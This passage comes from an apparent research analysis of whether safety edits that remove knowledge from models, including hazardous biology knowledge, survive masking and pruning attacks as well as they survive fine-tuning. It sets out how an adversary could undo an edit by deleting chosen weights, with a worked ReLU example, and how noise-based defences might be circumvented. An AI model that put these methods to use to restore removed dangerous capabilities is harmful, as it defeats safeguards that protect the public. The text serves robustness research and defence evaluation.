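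Rounding the pruned models to 4 bits resembles masking more closely, because simple rounding also leaves zeros at zero. It raised the average only from 8% to 12%, but recognition of French horns stood out, rising from 2% to 36%. If the rounding left the zeros unchanged, the surviving weights must still have held much of what the model needed to draw a French horn, and a suitable mask might also have restored that ability.

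As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose filling the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, so that an attacker cannot see where the deleted weights were. Their attack then reached only 6% to 11%. Against a mask, however, noise may be worse than zeros, because about half the random values will have the correct sign by chance, and an adversary could keep those and delete the rest. The adversary would have to know the signs or find the mask by search, and might still achieve little. When the researchers combined their estimated signs with sizes sampled from the surviving weights, recognition rose to only 16%.

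### Whether resistance to fine-tuning carries over to masks

Most of the durability figures for these edits come from fine-tuning, which changes the weights differently from a mask. Fine-tuning usually changes every weight slightly. With the usual optimiser, 50 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ change each weight by at most about 0.0005. If a typical weight has a magnitude of 0.02, the weight vector moves by at most about 2.5% of its length. Deleting 0.9% of the weights, as in the attack on RMU, moves the vector by √0.009, or 9.5% of its length, if the deleted weights are of average size. A defence such as SAM, which protects against small shifts around the edited weights, does not guarantee protection at a point several times further away.

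Making larger changes to the weights does not in itself give a mask an advantage over fine-tuning, because most large changes only damage a model, and fine-tuning can move each weight in whichever direction helps. In principle, unlimited fine-tuning can reproduce any mask by training the masked weights to zero, so an edit that withstood every possible fine-tuning run would also withstand every mask. Experiments, however, try only a few runs, with limited data and steps.

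A small example shows how an edit can resist fine-tuning and still be undone by a mask. Suppose a ReLU neuron carries a fact by receiving an input of 3 and outputting 3. An edit adds a second input of −100, so the neuron outputs 0. Small changes to the neuron's incoming weights leave its output at 0, so their gradients are zero and fine-tuning has no signal to repair the neuron. A mask that deletes the second input restores the output to 3. A gradient-based ranking would overlook that input because its gradient is zero, but an adversary could find it by trying deletions or by noticing its unusual size.

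The opposite also happens, since fine-tuning can strengthen a weakened path that no mask can restore.

Fine-tuning has usually been a stronger attack than masking, as it was against the three edited Zephyr models on hazardous biology. However, nobody designed those edits to resist fine-tuning. A developer who adjusts an edit until it passes fine-tuning tests may end up with one that is weak against other attacks, so fine-tuning may not be the stronger attack against the newer methods.

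The reason an edit resists relearning is a better guide to whether it would withstand a mask than its resistance score. A filtered model resists relearning because the facts are absent, which also protects it against any mask that does not itself supply them. Nearly the same reasoning applies to distillation into a fresh network. The case for SSIUU is weaker but still relevant to masks, since it rests partly on signs that few suppressors formed. The explanation for MCU concerns the speed of gradual training, so a mask could succeed even if that explanation is entirely correct.

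In one direct test, the tamper-resistant model of Che and colleagues largely withstood both fine-tuning and routine pruning with Wanda. But the model had also lost much of its fluency, and Wanda does not target the weights that an edit changed.
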